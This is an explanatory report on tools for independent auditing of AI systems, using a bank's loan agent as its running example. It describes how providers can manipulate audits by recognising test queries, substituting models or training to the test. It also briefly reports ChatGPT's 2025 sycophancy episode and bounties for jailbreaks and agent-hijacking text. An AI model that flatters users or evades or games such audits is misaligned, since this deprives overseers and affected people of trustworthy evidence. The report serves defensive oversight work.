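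OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will be able to sample from checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and see monitoring records and transcripts from training and testing. This access would fill some of the gaps in the Hugging Face investigation, but in the first phase it covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring, along the lines of a proposal METR published on 14 October.

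Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

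Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The terms support that criticism, since OpenAI provides the resources each assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow an unexpected lead beyond them. Still, the redaction rule is better than an unrestricted veto because readers can find out that something is missing and how much it matters.

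### What open software could supply

Companies usually negotiate access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. Open software can't make an unwilling company cooperate, but it could make access cheaper to grant and easier to monitor. For an audit of bias between districts, the bank could issue a permit in a standard format that its servers enforce:

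| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Three named members of a university team |
| System | Scoring model 4.2, identified by the hash of its files |
| Access | Scores for invented applicants; no weights or customer records |
| Budget | 10,000 queries, half for each district |
| Period | 1 to 30 November |
| Query log | Hash chain, with a copy for each side |
| Publication | The auditor publishes; the bank may request redaction of trade secrets |

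The servers would enforce these terms through a scoped credential, a digital key that works only for the listed people, model and dates. If someone stole it, they could use the remaining queries but couldn't download the model or open the applicant's file. The bank could cancel the key at any time, but the log should record the cancellation in case the bank did it because the auditor had found something.

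A standard audit interface would accept the same requests at every company, whether for outputs, probabilities or the activations of a chosen layer, so an auditor could run the same tests at a second bank without rewriting them. Each answer would include the hash of the model that the company claims to have used. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Parts of this interface already exist. Inspect can run the tests, and NNsight can request activations from a model on someone else's computers.

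The query budget should depend on the question the auditor is trying to answer. Five thousand applicants per district give the standard error of 0.01 calculated earlier, while a few hundred would be too few to detect a modest gap. For language models, the permit should also set a token limit that can be raised if the material turns out to be as long as the transcripts at OpenAI. A budget makes a large model harder to copy, but it can't protect a simple formula that someone could work out from four answers. For such a model, the bank could return only approvals and refusals, which are enough to measure a gap in approval rates.

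Logging queries protects both sides. The bank can look for signs that someone is copying its model, and the auditor can prove which answers it received. If the bank signs each answer together with the hash of the query, it can't later deny having sent that answer. Proving that version 4.2 produced the answer from that application would also require secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. The bank can read the queries as they arrive, so it can learn what the auditor suspects. An auditor can hide the purpose by mixing in unrelated queries, but those use up the budget.

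A redaction record would put METR's statements into a common format. For each cut, it would give the kind of information removed, who requested the cut and why, and whether the auditor considers the missing information important to the conclusion. It would also contain a hash of the report taken before any cuts, so that a court or regulator that later obtained the full report could check that it was the original.

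## Verifying a closed model without disclosing it

Suppose the bank lets a university team submit invented applications, and the team finds that version 4.2 approves applicants from two districts at almost the same rate. The bank knows which applications came from the team. It could have changed some answers before returning them, or used a fairer model for the team than for its customers. The team could rule out both with a copy of the model, but the bank wants to keep it secret.

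### Manipulated audits

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's public ad library. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The library then looked free of scams to the regulators, although Meta had not filtered them out systematically.

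The bank may need to change very few answers to hide bias. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates in two districts and tolerates a gap of up to ε. If the true gap is d and the smaller group in the test has n applicants, each changed answer closes the gap by at most 1/n. The bank therefore has to change at least (d − ε) × n answers. With 200 applicants from each district, a true gap of 0.06 and a tolerance of 0.05, changing two of the 400 answers is enough.

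*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees the model only through one interface can't detect a manipulation that brings the gap within the tolerance. Such an audit establishes only that the interface is fair, not that the bank's lending is. A company can also pass an audit honestly and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that changes its model this way but keeps the same answers to the audited queries, so an auditor who repeats those queries can't detect the change.

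The auditor therefore needs another source of information. In simulations, Goyal and colleagues found that access to the model's internals helps somewhat. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor works out in advance which sets of answers are likely and treats an unlikely set as a sign of manipulation.

The auditor can also plant queries with known answers, such as applications from real customers who have shared their decision letters. If the bank changes m of N answers, and q is the chance that it fails to recognise a planted query, then k planted queries expose the manipulation with probability:

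1 − (1 − q × m/N)ᵏ

If q is 0.8, five planted queries would catch two changes in 400 only 2% of the time, and fifty would catch them 18% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues try to force the company to change more answers by hiding the test in a larger set. The bank would have to answer 2,000 applications and commit to the answers before the auditor retrieves 400 of them. To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at that answer's position and zeros everywhere else. The bank's server multiplies each answer by its entry in the list and adds up the results, which leaves only the wanted answer, still encrypted. The auditor then decrypts it, and the bank never learns which answer was retrieved. With a small set of answers, a retrieval takes about a millisecond.

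In experiments on data about credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the calculated chance of catching a company that hid half its bias. But the calculation assumes the company wants at least an 80% chance of passing and so changes extra answers in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. A bank that accepted a 50% chance of passing could change about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and planted queries would be no more likely to catch it.

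### Comparing two services

The bank may itself be a victim of substitution if it rents its language model from a provider that secretly uses a cheaper one. When the promised model is open, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. A common method calculates a distance D between the two sets of answers, A and B:

D = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

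Suppose the trusted copy opens the payslip first 80% of the time and the lending rules first 20% of the time, while the provider's model opens each first half the time. If similarity is 1 for two identical choices and 0 for two different ones, then D = 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. D would be close to zero for two copies of the same model. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor shuffles the answers between A and B many times and checks how often D is at least 0.18 for the shuffled sets.

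In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues used a test of this kind on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may have compressed the model or changed its settings for ordinary reasons, so the differences don't prove fraud.

Newer tests address particular weaknesses in earlier ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the real model. Its test ranks each answer among answers from a trusted copy of the real model, and the ranks should be evenly spread if the models are the same. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses, because comparing wording can lead an auditor to accuse an honest provider. It detected substitution in all 630 model pairs tested.

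A provider might also use a different model for only a tenth of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how improbable each answer is under the promised model, in standard deviations from a typical answer. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. *API-TAIL* reports that other tests, once adjusted to tolerate an honest provider's choice of settings, have no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

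All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model or trusted answers for comparison. Nobody outside the bank has a copy of version 4.2, so the bank's auditor needs another way to find out which model produced an answer.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for running audits in one, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a later version. If the bank and its auditor used an enclave, the main steps would be:

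1. The chip maker builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The maker also publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's signatures.
2. The bank or the auditor starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computer. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes, together with a new random number from whoever is checking. The random number prevents the cloud company from reusing an old report.
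3. Both sides compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected. This works only if anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same files.
4. The bank sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The software runs the test while the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
6. The enclave releases the result with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test and the result. It then shuts down and destroys its keys.

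Schnabl and colleagues would publish this signed statement, called an attestation, in a public log and run the everyday service in an enclave too. That enclave loads only a model whose hash matches the audited one, and it signs each answer, so the bank couldn't pass the audit with one model and reject applicants with another. An enclave can also compress a model and sign the hashes of both versions, linking the compressed copy to the original.

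Schnabl and colleagues tested the audit step with a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves were very slow because they ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). The model produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model, running on a GPU outside an enclave, produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000, about 48 times less. Much of the difference in cost came from the processors, since the same test on them without an enclave cost $2.61. They expected that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

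Such GPUs have since made larger trials possible. In 2024 Anthropic and UK AISI tried the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. PySyft, open-source software developed by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the trial. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had anything secret to protect.

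In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, brought unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on Nvidia's 2023 tests rather than the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

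*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't see the test prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. According to Trask and colleagues' more cautious technical report, the evaluators could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. They also could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google on several points that the hardware was meant to establish. AVERI knowingly accepted that only part of the code could be inspected.

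Even a complete version of the method depends on the chip maker. If the chips' secrets leak, or the maker mishandles its certification keys, someone could forge an attestation. Schnabl and colleagues cite weaknesses found in enclaves that let an attacker infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the enclave while it runs, or trick the computer into treating two memory addresses as the same place. The auditor should therefore reject chips that lack the latest security updates. If the test runs on chips from several makers, results are harder to fake, but an attacker has more chances to steal the model.

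### Proving a result mathematically

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the chip maker with a check that anyone can carry out. The bank first publishes a commitment to version 4.2, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It later proves that the committed model gives a certain output for a certain input. If this proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

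Such proofs are useful because a calculation can be much easier to check than to do. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing A × B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Instead, a checker can pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether A × (B × r) = C × r, which takes only three million. If any entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the numbers in r come from a large enough range.

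In this simple version, the checker can see all three matrices. Systems for language models use a related technique, sumcheck. The company commits to the weights and intermediate results, then answers random checks about them. It can generate the checks itself by hashing its commitments, so it can't pick checks that a false result would pass. Zero-knowledge systems also add random values to hide what the answers would otherwise reveal.

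*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents an open-source system that proves every step of a language model's answer. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, generating the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable can only prove a calculation that always gives exactly the same result, so Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely token in 86.3% of positions and scored 8.3% worse on a standard measure of prediction error. The company would have to serve this version to its customers, because the proof doesn't apply to the original.

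Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal the weights. Solberg intends Sable for open models for now. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof covers only one token of an answer, and an optional proof checks every token against a looser standard.

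| System | Model | Proving time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds | 16 tokens, without a GPU |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Checking takes 2.36 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | 512 tokens; sum of separate measurements |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | 4,096 tokens; not zero-knowledge |
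| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second | 1,024-token windows, in batches of 24 |

The DeepProve time comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and the zkLLM time from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table is not a ranking.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the company commit to all the intermediate results and reveal a randomly chosen path through them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but the company has to reveal the weights along the path. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves randomly chosen layers, and reports one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. If a company altered one layer out of 80, an auditor who checked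 eight would catch it only 10% of the time. But a company that secretly uses a different, cheaper model would usually have changed every layer, so a few checks could be enough.

### Proving a fairness result

A company can also prove a result over many test cases. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) orders the steps so that the company can't prepare its model for the test. For the bank, the auditor would first choose the measure, such as the gap between two districts, and the largest acceptable value. The bank would then commit to its model before the auditor chose the test applications. Finally, the bank would calculate the gap and prove that the committed model produced it.

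In this procedure, the proof would fail if the bank changed two of the 400 answers. But the result applies only to the chosen applications, so the auditor still needs enough applications that resemble those of real customers.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They added up the times measured for separate operations on synthetic data and did not time a complete audit. Committing to one of these models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the company does this only once per model.

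Proving how a company trained its model is much harder. When Liang and colleagues reran an earlier system on a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters, the commitment took an hour and the proof took ten minutes. Another system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank used the right table of past loans would do better to retrain version 4.2 under a confidentiality agreement.

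### Studying private data remotely

Some questions are about a company's records, not its model. To find out whether the bank refuses an unusually high share of applicants who are paid fortnightly, an auditor needs thousands of real applications, which the bank can't simply hand over.

PySyft lets outsiders analyse such data without receiving a copy. The company publishes a mock dataset with the same columns as the real one but invented contents. The auditor writes a program, tests it on the mock data and submits it. If the company approves, its servers run the program on the real data and return only the result.

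Results can still expose people. If an auditor asks how many applicants were refused, and then how many were refused if one woman is left out, the difference reveals her outcome. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Noise that typically changes a count by two people would hide one woman's outcome, but would change an approval rate among 5,000 people by only 0.04 percentage points. The company also has to limit the number of questions, because an auditor could average out the noise by asking the same question repeatedly.

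The Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online, began supporting this kind of software in 2022. In 2023 OpenMined ran pilots with Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn. LinkedIn let outside researchers query about 70 million rows of data related to its recommendation algorithm, according to OpenDP, the open-source project that supplied the differential privacy tools. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) calls the Dailymotion pilot a proof of concept for letting outsiders study a platform using its private data.

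The companies in the pilots participated willingly. A less willing company could reject a program because the result might be embarrassing, or run the program on an edited dataset. The bank's log could make both harder to hide if it recorded every rejected program and the bank had published the roots of its records before the audit.

### Proving the refusal

If an auditor has tested version 4.2 and published the results with the bank's commitment, the bank could attach a proof to each refusal. The applicant's proof would show that the committed model returns a score of 540 for an income of €1,150 a month, debts of €640 and 31 months in the job. A consumer group could check the proof for her without seeing the weights. The bank might have run a different model that morning, but it could produce the proof only if version 4.2 gave the same score.

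The scoring model is tiny compared with a language model, so the proof should take far less computation than those in the table. But if version 4.2 is a simple formula, a proof won't stop anyone from copying it from a few exact scores.

The proof would be valid even if the income were wrong. To cover the earlier step, the bank could run its agent in an enclave and get an attestation that a particular language model, with a particular system prompt, read €1,150 a month from the uploaded payslip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar use of secure hardware for decisions on public grants. It cites a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, surrounding software and system prompt it has approved. The attestation would give the applicant evidence that the agent made the mistake and that nobody changed the figure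 afterwards. But someone would still have to check the payslip to see that the figure was wrong, and an attestation can't show that a payslip is genuine.

The proof also would not show that 600 is a reasonable minimum score, or that the letter gives the real reason for the refusal. The bank could turn people away without running version 4.2, so the auditor would have to check that every refusal letter has a proof.

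## Reporting findings so that others can check them

Suppose an auditor tests the bank's agent on 500 invented fortnightly payslips and reports that it mistook 50 of them (10%) for monthly ones. The bank replies that its own staff ran a similar test and found errors in only 2%. A regulator can't settle this from the two percentages, because either side may have chosen unusual payslips, tested a different version or miscounted. An audit result is evidence and needs checking, just as the bank's log does. Diakopoulos (2026) adds a practical reason in *Auditing AI Behavior*: a company has less room to dispute what the findings mean for it when it can find less to criticise in the audit's methods.

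### What a second auditor needs

| Item | Entry for the payslip audit | What a second auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The agent reads the pay period correctly at least 99% of the time | Whether the test fits the claim |
| Version | Hashes or dated names of the agent, language model and system prompt | Whether the bank has changed anything since |
| Access | Uploading files and reading tool calls; no activations | What the first auditor could not have seen |
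| Prompts | All 500 payslips and the application forms | Whether they resemble real applications |
| Sampling | How the auditor designed the payslips; model settings; one run each | Whether the auditor picked hard cases |
| Scoring code | The program that compares the income sent with the correct one | Whether it counts errors properly |
| Raw transcripts | All 500, including runs that crashed | Whether the total is right |
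| Redactions | What the auditor removed, at whose request, and why | Whether the missing parts could change the result |

A second auditor who has the transcripts and the scoring code can recount the 50 errors without contacting the bank. A recount would reveal an arithmetic mistake but not edited transcripts. To rule out editing, the second auditor has to run the same payslips again, which requires the bank to have kept the same version of its system. Testing new payslips would show whether the finding holds beyond the first auditor's examples.

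The second result can differ from the first by chance. If the true error rate is 10%, two audits of 500 payslips each will come within about 3.7 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A second auditor who found 7% would not have contradicted the first, but chance is a poor explanation for the bank's 2%.

Small differences in how a score is calculated can change it substantially. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs measure N in tokens and others in words. For the same predictions, Llama 2 7B scores 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words, and both numbers are called "perplexity".

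The same team reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the results with the official records, answer by answer. For one benchmark, the same instructions had selected different test questions, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. For another, one model's official records contained only empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced text. Nobody could have found either cause from the average scores.

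### Formats for people and for programs

Leon Staufer and colleagues designed *Audit Cards* to record the context that a score leaves out. A card describes who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card should also state what would make the result expire, such as the bank's switch to a new language model. Auditors can put all this in an ordinary report instead of a separate document. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't guarantee its entries are true.

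Every Eval Ever is a machine-readable format for test results. Each test run gets a file in JSON, a common format for structured data, with fields for the model, the settings, the scores, who ran the test and their relationship to the developer. An optional second file holds every prompt, answer and tool call. If a setting is unknown, its field stays empty so that nobody mistakes a default value for the real one. Converters can produce these files from the logs of Inspect and two other evaluation tools.

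The project also runs a public collection, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Contributors can't edit a record once the project has accepted it, but they can add a correction or a retraction. The collection keeps conflicting results. For example, LLaMA 65B, an older model, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the evaluators used different software.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these files with descriptions of the benchmarks. Its website traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it comes from. When information is missing, the site shows researchers which fields are absent and gives policymakers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

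An auditor of the bank would need both a machine-readable file and an audit card. Another auditor's software could use the file to repeat the count. The card would show, for instance, that the bank had paid for the audit.

### What published reports leave out

Ojewale and colleagues found few tools for communicating audit results, and the results themselves have large gaps. Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators:

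| Information | Reports that included it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time available | 7 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the report before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| Conditions under which the results expire | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection or contracts mostly described people hired to take the tests for comparison, not the evaluators. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, and only two on the auditors' access. These counts measure only whether a report mentioned something, not how good the evaluation was. Some later reports are more open, such as METR's account of its terms at OpenAI.

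Reuel and colleagues checked a much larger set of results for the settings needed to repeat a test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. Tests of agents also need a plan and limits for the run, which were missing every time. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In these cases, the developers reported none of the basic settings, and the outsiders reported 16.6% of them.

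Results from more than one party were available for only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of the 94 may not be real disagreements. Some missing settings may be in papers or logs that the collection doesn't cover, but a reader who has to search there for a setting such as temperature still can't easily repeat the test.

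### Reports from users and researchers

Customers and independent researchers come across many faults outside formal audits. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a flaw, which could lead to a breach of a safety or security policy or to other unwanted effects, and an incident, which has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The agent's tendency to misread fortnightly payslips is a flaw, and the applicant's rejection is an incident.

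Incident databases collect such events. The AI Incident Database publishes submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor gathers news reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that governments should collect safety statistics too. Without them, he says, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. But Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that these databases mostly contain news events involving many different systems. They can show roughly how often a type of harm makes the news, but not how one bank's agent treats its applicants, because a single refused loan would rarely be reported.

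Software security has an older system called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and then the details become public. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contacts all the makers. It can also issue a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. AI needs coordinators too, because a fault in the bank's language model could affect every lender that uses it.

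Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors with similar models. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two had a field for whether the flaw was already public, which recipients need to know to decide which reports are urgent.

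### The 2025 proposal and its adoption

In March 2025, 34 experts in AI, law, security and policy proposed a common system. As Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise it, the proposal has four parts:

- **A standard flaw report** identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it also gives how often they occur.
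- **A safe harbour** is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Without one, terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter honest testers.
- **Flaw bounties** reward people for reporting safety problems as well as security holes.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center** passes each report to every company affected.

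A month earlier, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) had found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside evaluators.

Bounties have since expanded, with large exceptions. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's October 2025 programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hidden instructions that hijack a model, and alignment problems, although Google still wants to hear about them. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began paying for some safety problems that aren't security holes, including text that hijacks a user's agent, if it works at least half the time. A similar threshold for ordinary errors would exclude the payslip flaw, which occurs in 10% of cases but could affect thousands of people. OpenAI accepts some jailbreaks in private programmes, but participants in its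 biology bounty have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it harder for others to check their findings.

Legal protection is also partial. In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to waive some terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers only systems that the customer owns or controls, so the bank could permit tests of its scoring model but not of a language model it rents.

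The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research. However, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. New laws may not extend that protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten American state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security research done with AI.

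FLARE-AI, an open-source website, implements the standard report. It asks six required questions and up to 24 optional ones, then produces a machine-readable report that the user can download or send to several organisations at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the site opened in July 2026. Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, whose staff can review them and alert the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This is much of what the proposed coordination centre would do. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

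### From a complaint to redress

FLARE-AI is for general-purpose AI, so the applicant would start with the bank. She asks for her data, sees an income of €1,150 a month, and sends a complaint with her payslip attached. The bank should open a case and preserve the trace at once, because the firm that runs the scoring model may delete its part of the trace after six months. An employee compares the payslip with the tool call, corrects the income to €2,490 and reruns version 4.2. Since the model would have approved her at €1,500, she should get a new decision in her favour. If the bank refuses to correct the figure, she can take the case to the data protection authority or a court.

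Her case alone doesn't show that anyone else has the same problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose collecting reports about one system, grouping them over time, and deciding what pattern would call for action. In one of their examples, a non-profit collects complaints from a bank's loan applicants, finds a group with an unusually high refusal rate, and gathers evidence for a discrimination case. They know of no such public scheme for AI in wide use.

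Public complaints can get a problem fixed quickly. In April 2025, users posted so many examples of ChatGPT flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas that OpenAI withdrew the update responsible after about a week. But people whose applications are refused don't see each other's refusal letters, so someone has to collect their cases.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical method for this, which checks for a pattern each time a report arrives. In a simple version, suppose 10% of the bank's applicants are paid fortnightly. If they were no more likely than others to complain, they would make about 10% of the complaints. The test compares this with the possibility that they make 50%:

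- The score starts at 1.
- Each complaint from someone paid fortnightly multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.
- Each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

If there is no real difference, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. Someone who tests 100 groups can raise the threshold to 2,000 to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. If six of the first eight complaints come from people paid fortnightly, the score is 5⁶ × 0.56², or about 4,800, which exceeds 2,000. On real mortgage and vaccine data, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data from the original discoveries.

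A high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because the test depends on who complains. People paid fortnightly might complain more often for some other reason, and people who never learn which income the bank used may not complain at all. The test also requires the complaint form to ask about pay periods and the bank to disclose how many of its applicants are paid fortnightly.

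The bank's staff could scan its traces for misread payslips and rerun the scoring model with the right figures. The bank could then reopen the wrongful refusals, including those of people who never complained, and send the language model's provider a flaw report. If the bank won't do this, a regulator or court would need the auditor's evidence to order it to.

### Publishing without doing harm

A company may object that publishing everything would expose customers, help criminals, or let developers train their models to pass the test. These concerns are fair, but each justifies withholding different information.

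The auditor can publish all 500 invented payslips because they describe no real person. For real applicants' payslips, the auditor could publish totals by type of error and let a second auditor inspect the originals at the bank. If the auditor redacts anything else, they should summarize the redactions so that readers know whether they can still repeat the count.

To prevent misuse, the auditor can release findings in stages, first to the bank and the model's provider, then to other lenders, and finally to the public. The payslip error only makes people look poorer, so publishing it early would do little harm. But if the agent mistook a quarterly bonus for monthly pay, dishonest applicants could use the error to inflate their incomes, and a delay would make sense. According to Johnson, Anthropic's disclosure policy is to support researchers' right to publish but ask them to coordinate the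 timing. The auditor should set a deadline, or a company could postpone publication indefinitely. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports on a server by default.

An auditor can hold back some test items to detect whether a system has been trained to the test. The auditor could make 1,000 payslips by the same method, use 500 in the published audit, and keep the other 500 where the bank can't see them. Publishing a hash of the hidden set would let the auditor prove later that it hadn't changed. If the bank announces a repair and the agent then reads all 500 published payslips correctly but still misreads 50 of the hidden ones, the bank has taught it the examples without fixing the fault. If the auditor uploads the hidden set to the bank's servers, it works only once, because the bank can save a copy. Running the test in a secure enclave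 would let the auditor reuse the set.

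## Who builds, pays for and requires audit tools

A good collection of test payslips would be useful to every lender whose agent reads payslips. Suppose a collection covering the whole EU costs €300,000 a year to keep up to date and would save each of 100 lenders €20,000 a year. Together they would save €2 million a year, but no single lender will spend €300,000 to save €20,000. Fifteen lenders could split the bill and break even, but each would do better to drop out and let the others pay, because anyone can download an open tool for free.

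Companies have little reason to pay for tools that help outsiders inspect them. A bank that keeps a full trace of every loan refusal, for example, has to pay for storage and engineers' time, and when a refusal is wrong, the trace is evidence against the bank. Keeping traces wins few customers, since people comparing loans can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Applicants would benefit most from the traces, but they don't choose the bank's software.

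Traces help the bank's own engineers find faults. That is probably why many companies contribute to OpenTelemetry, while Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports. Companies pay for the tools they need to run their own systems, so tools that only outsiders need require other funding.

### Keeping tools in repair

A popular tool can still be neglected. LIME is still widely used, although nobody seems to be repairing it. SHAP was also becoming neglected until volunteers began fixing its bugs in their own copy. The main project merged their work in 2023 and has kept releasing new versions since.

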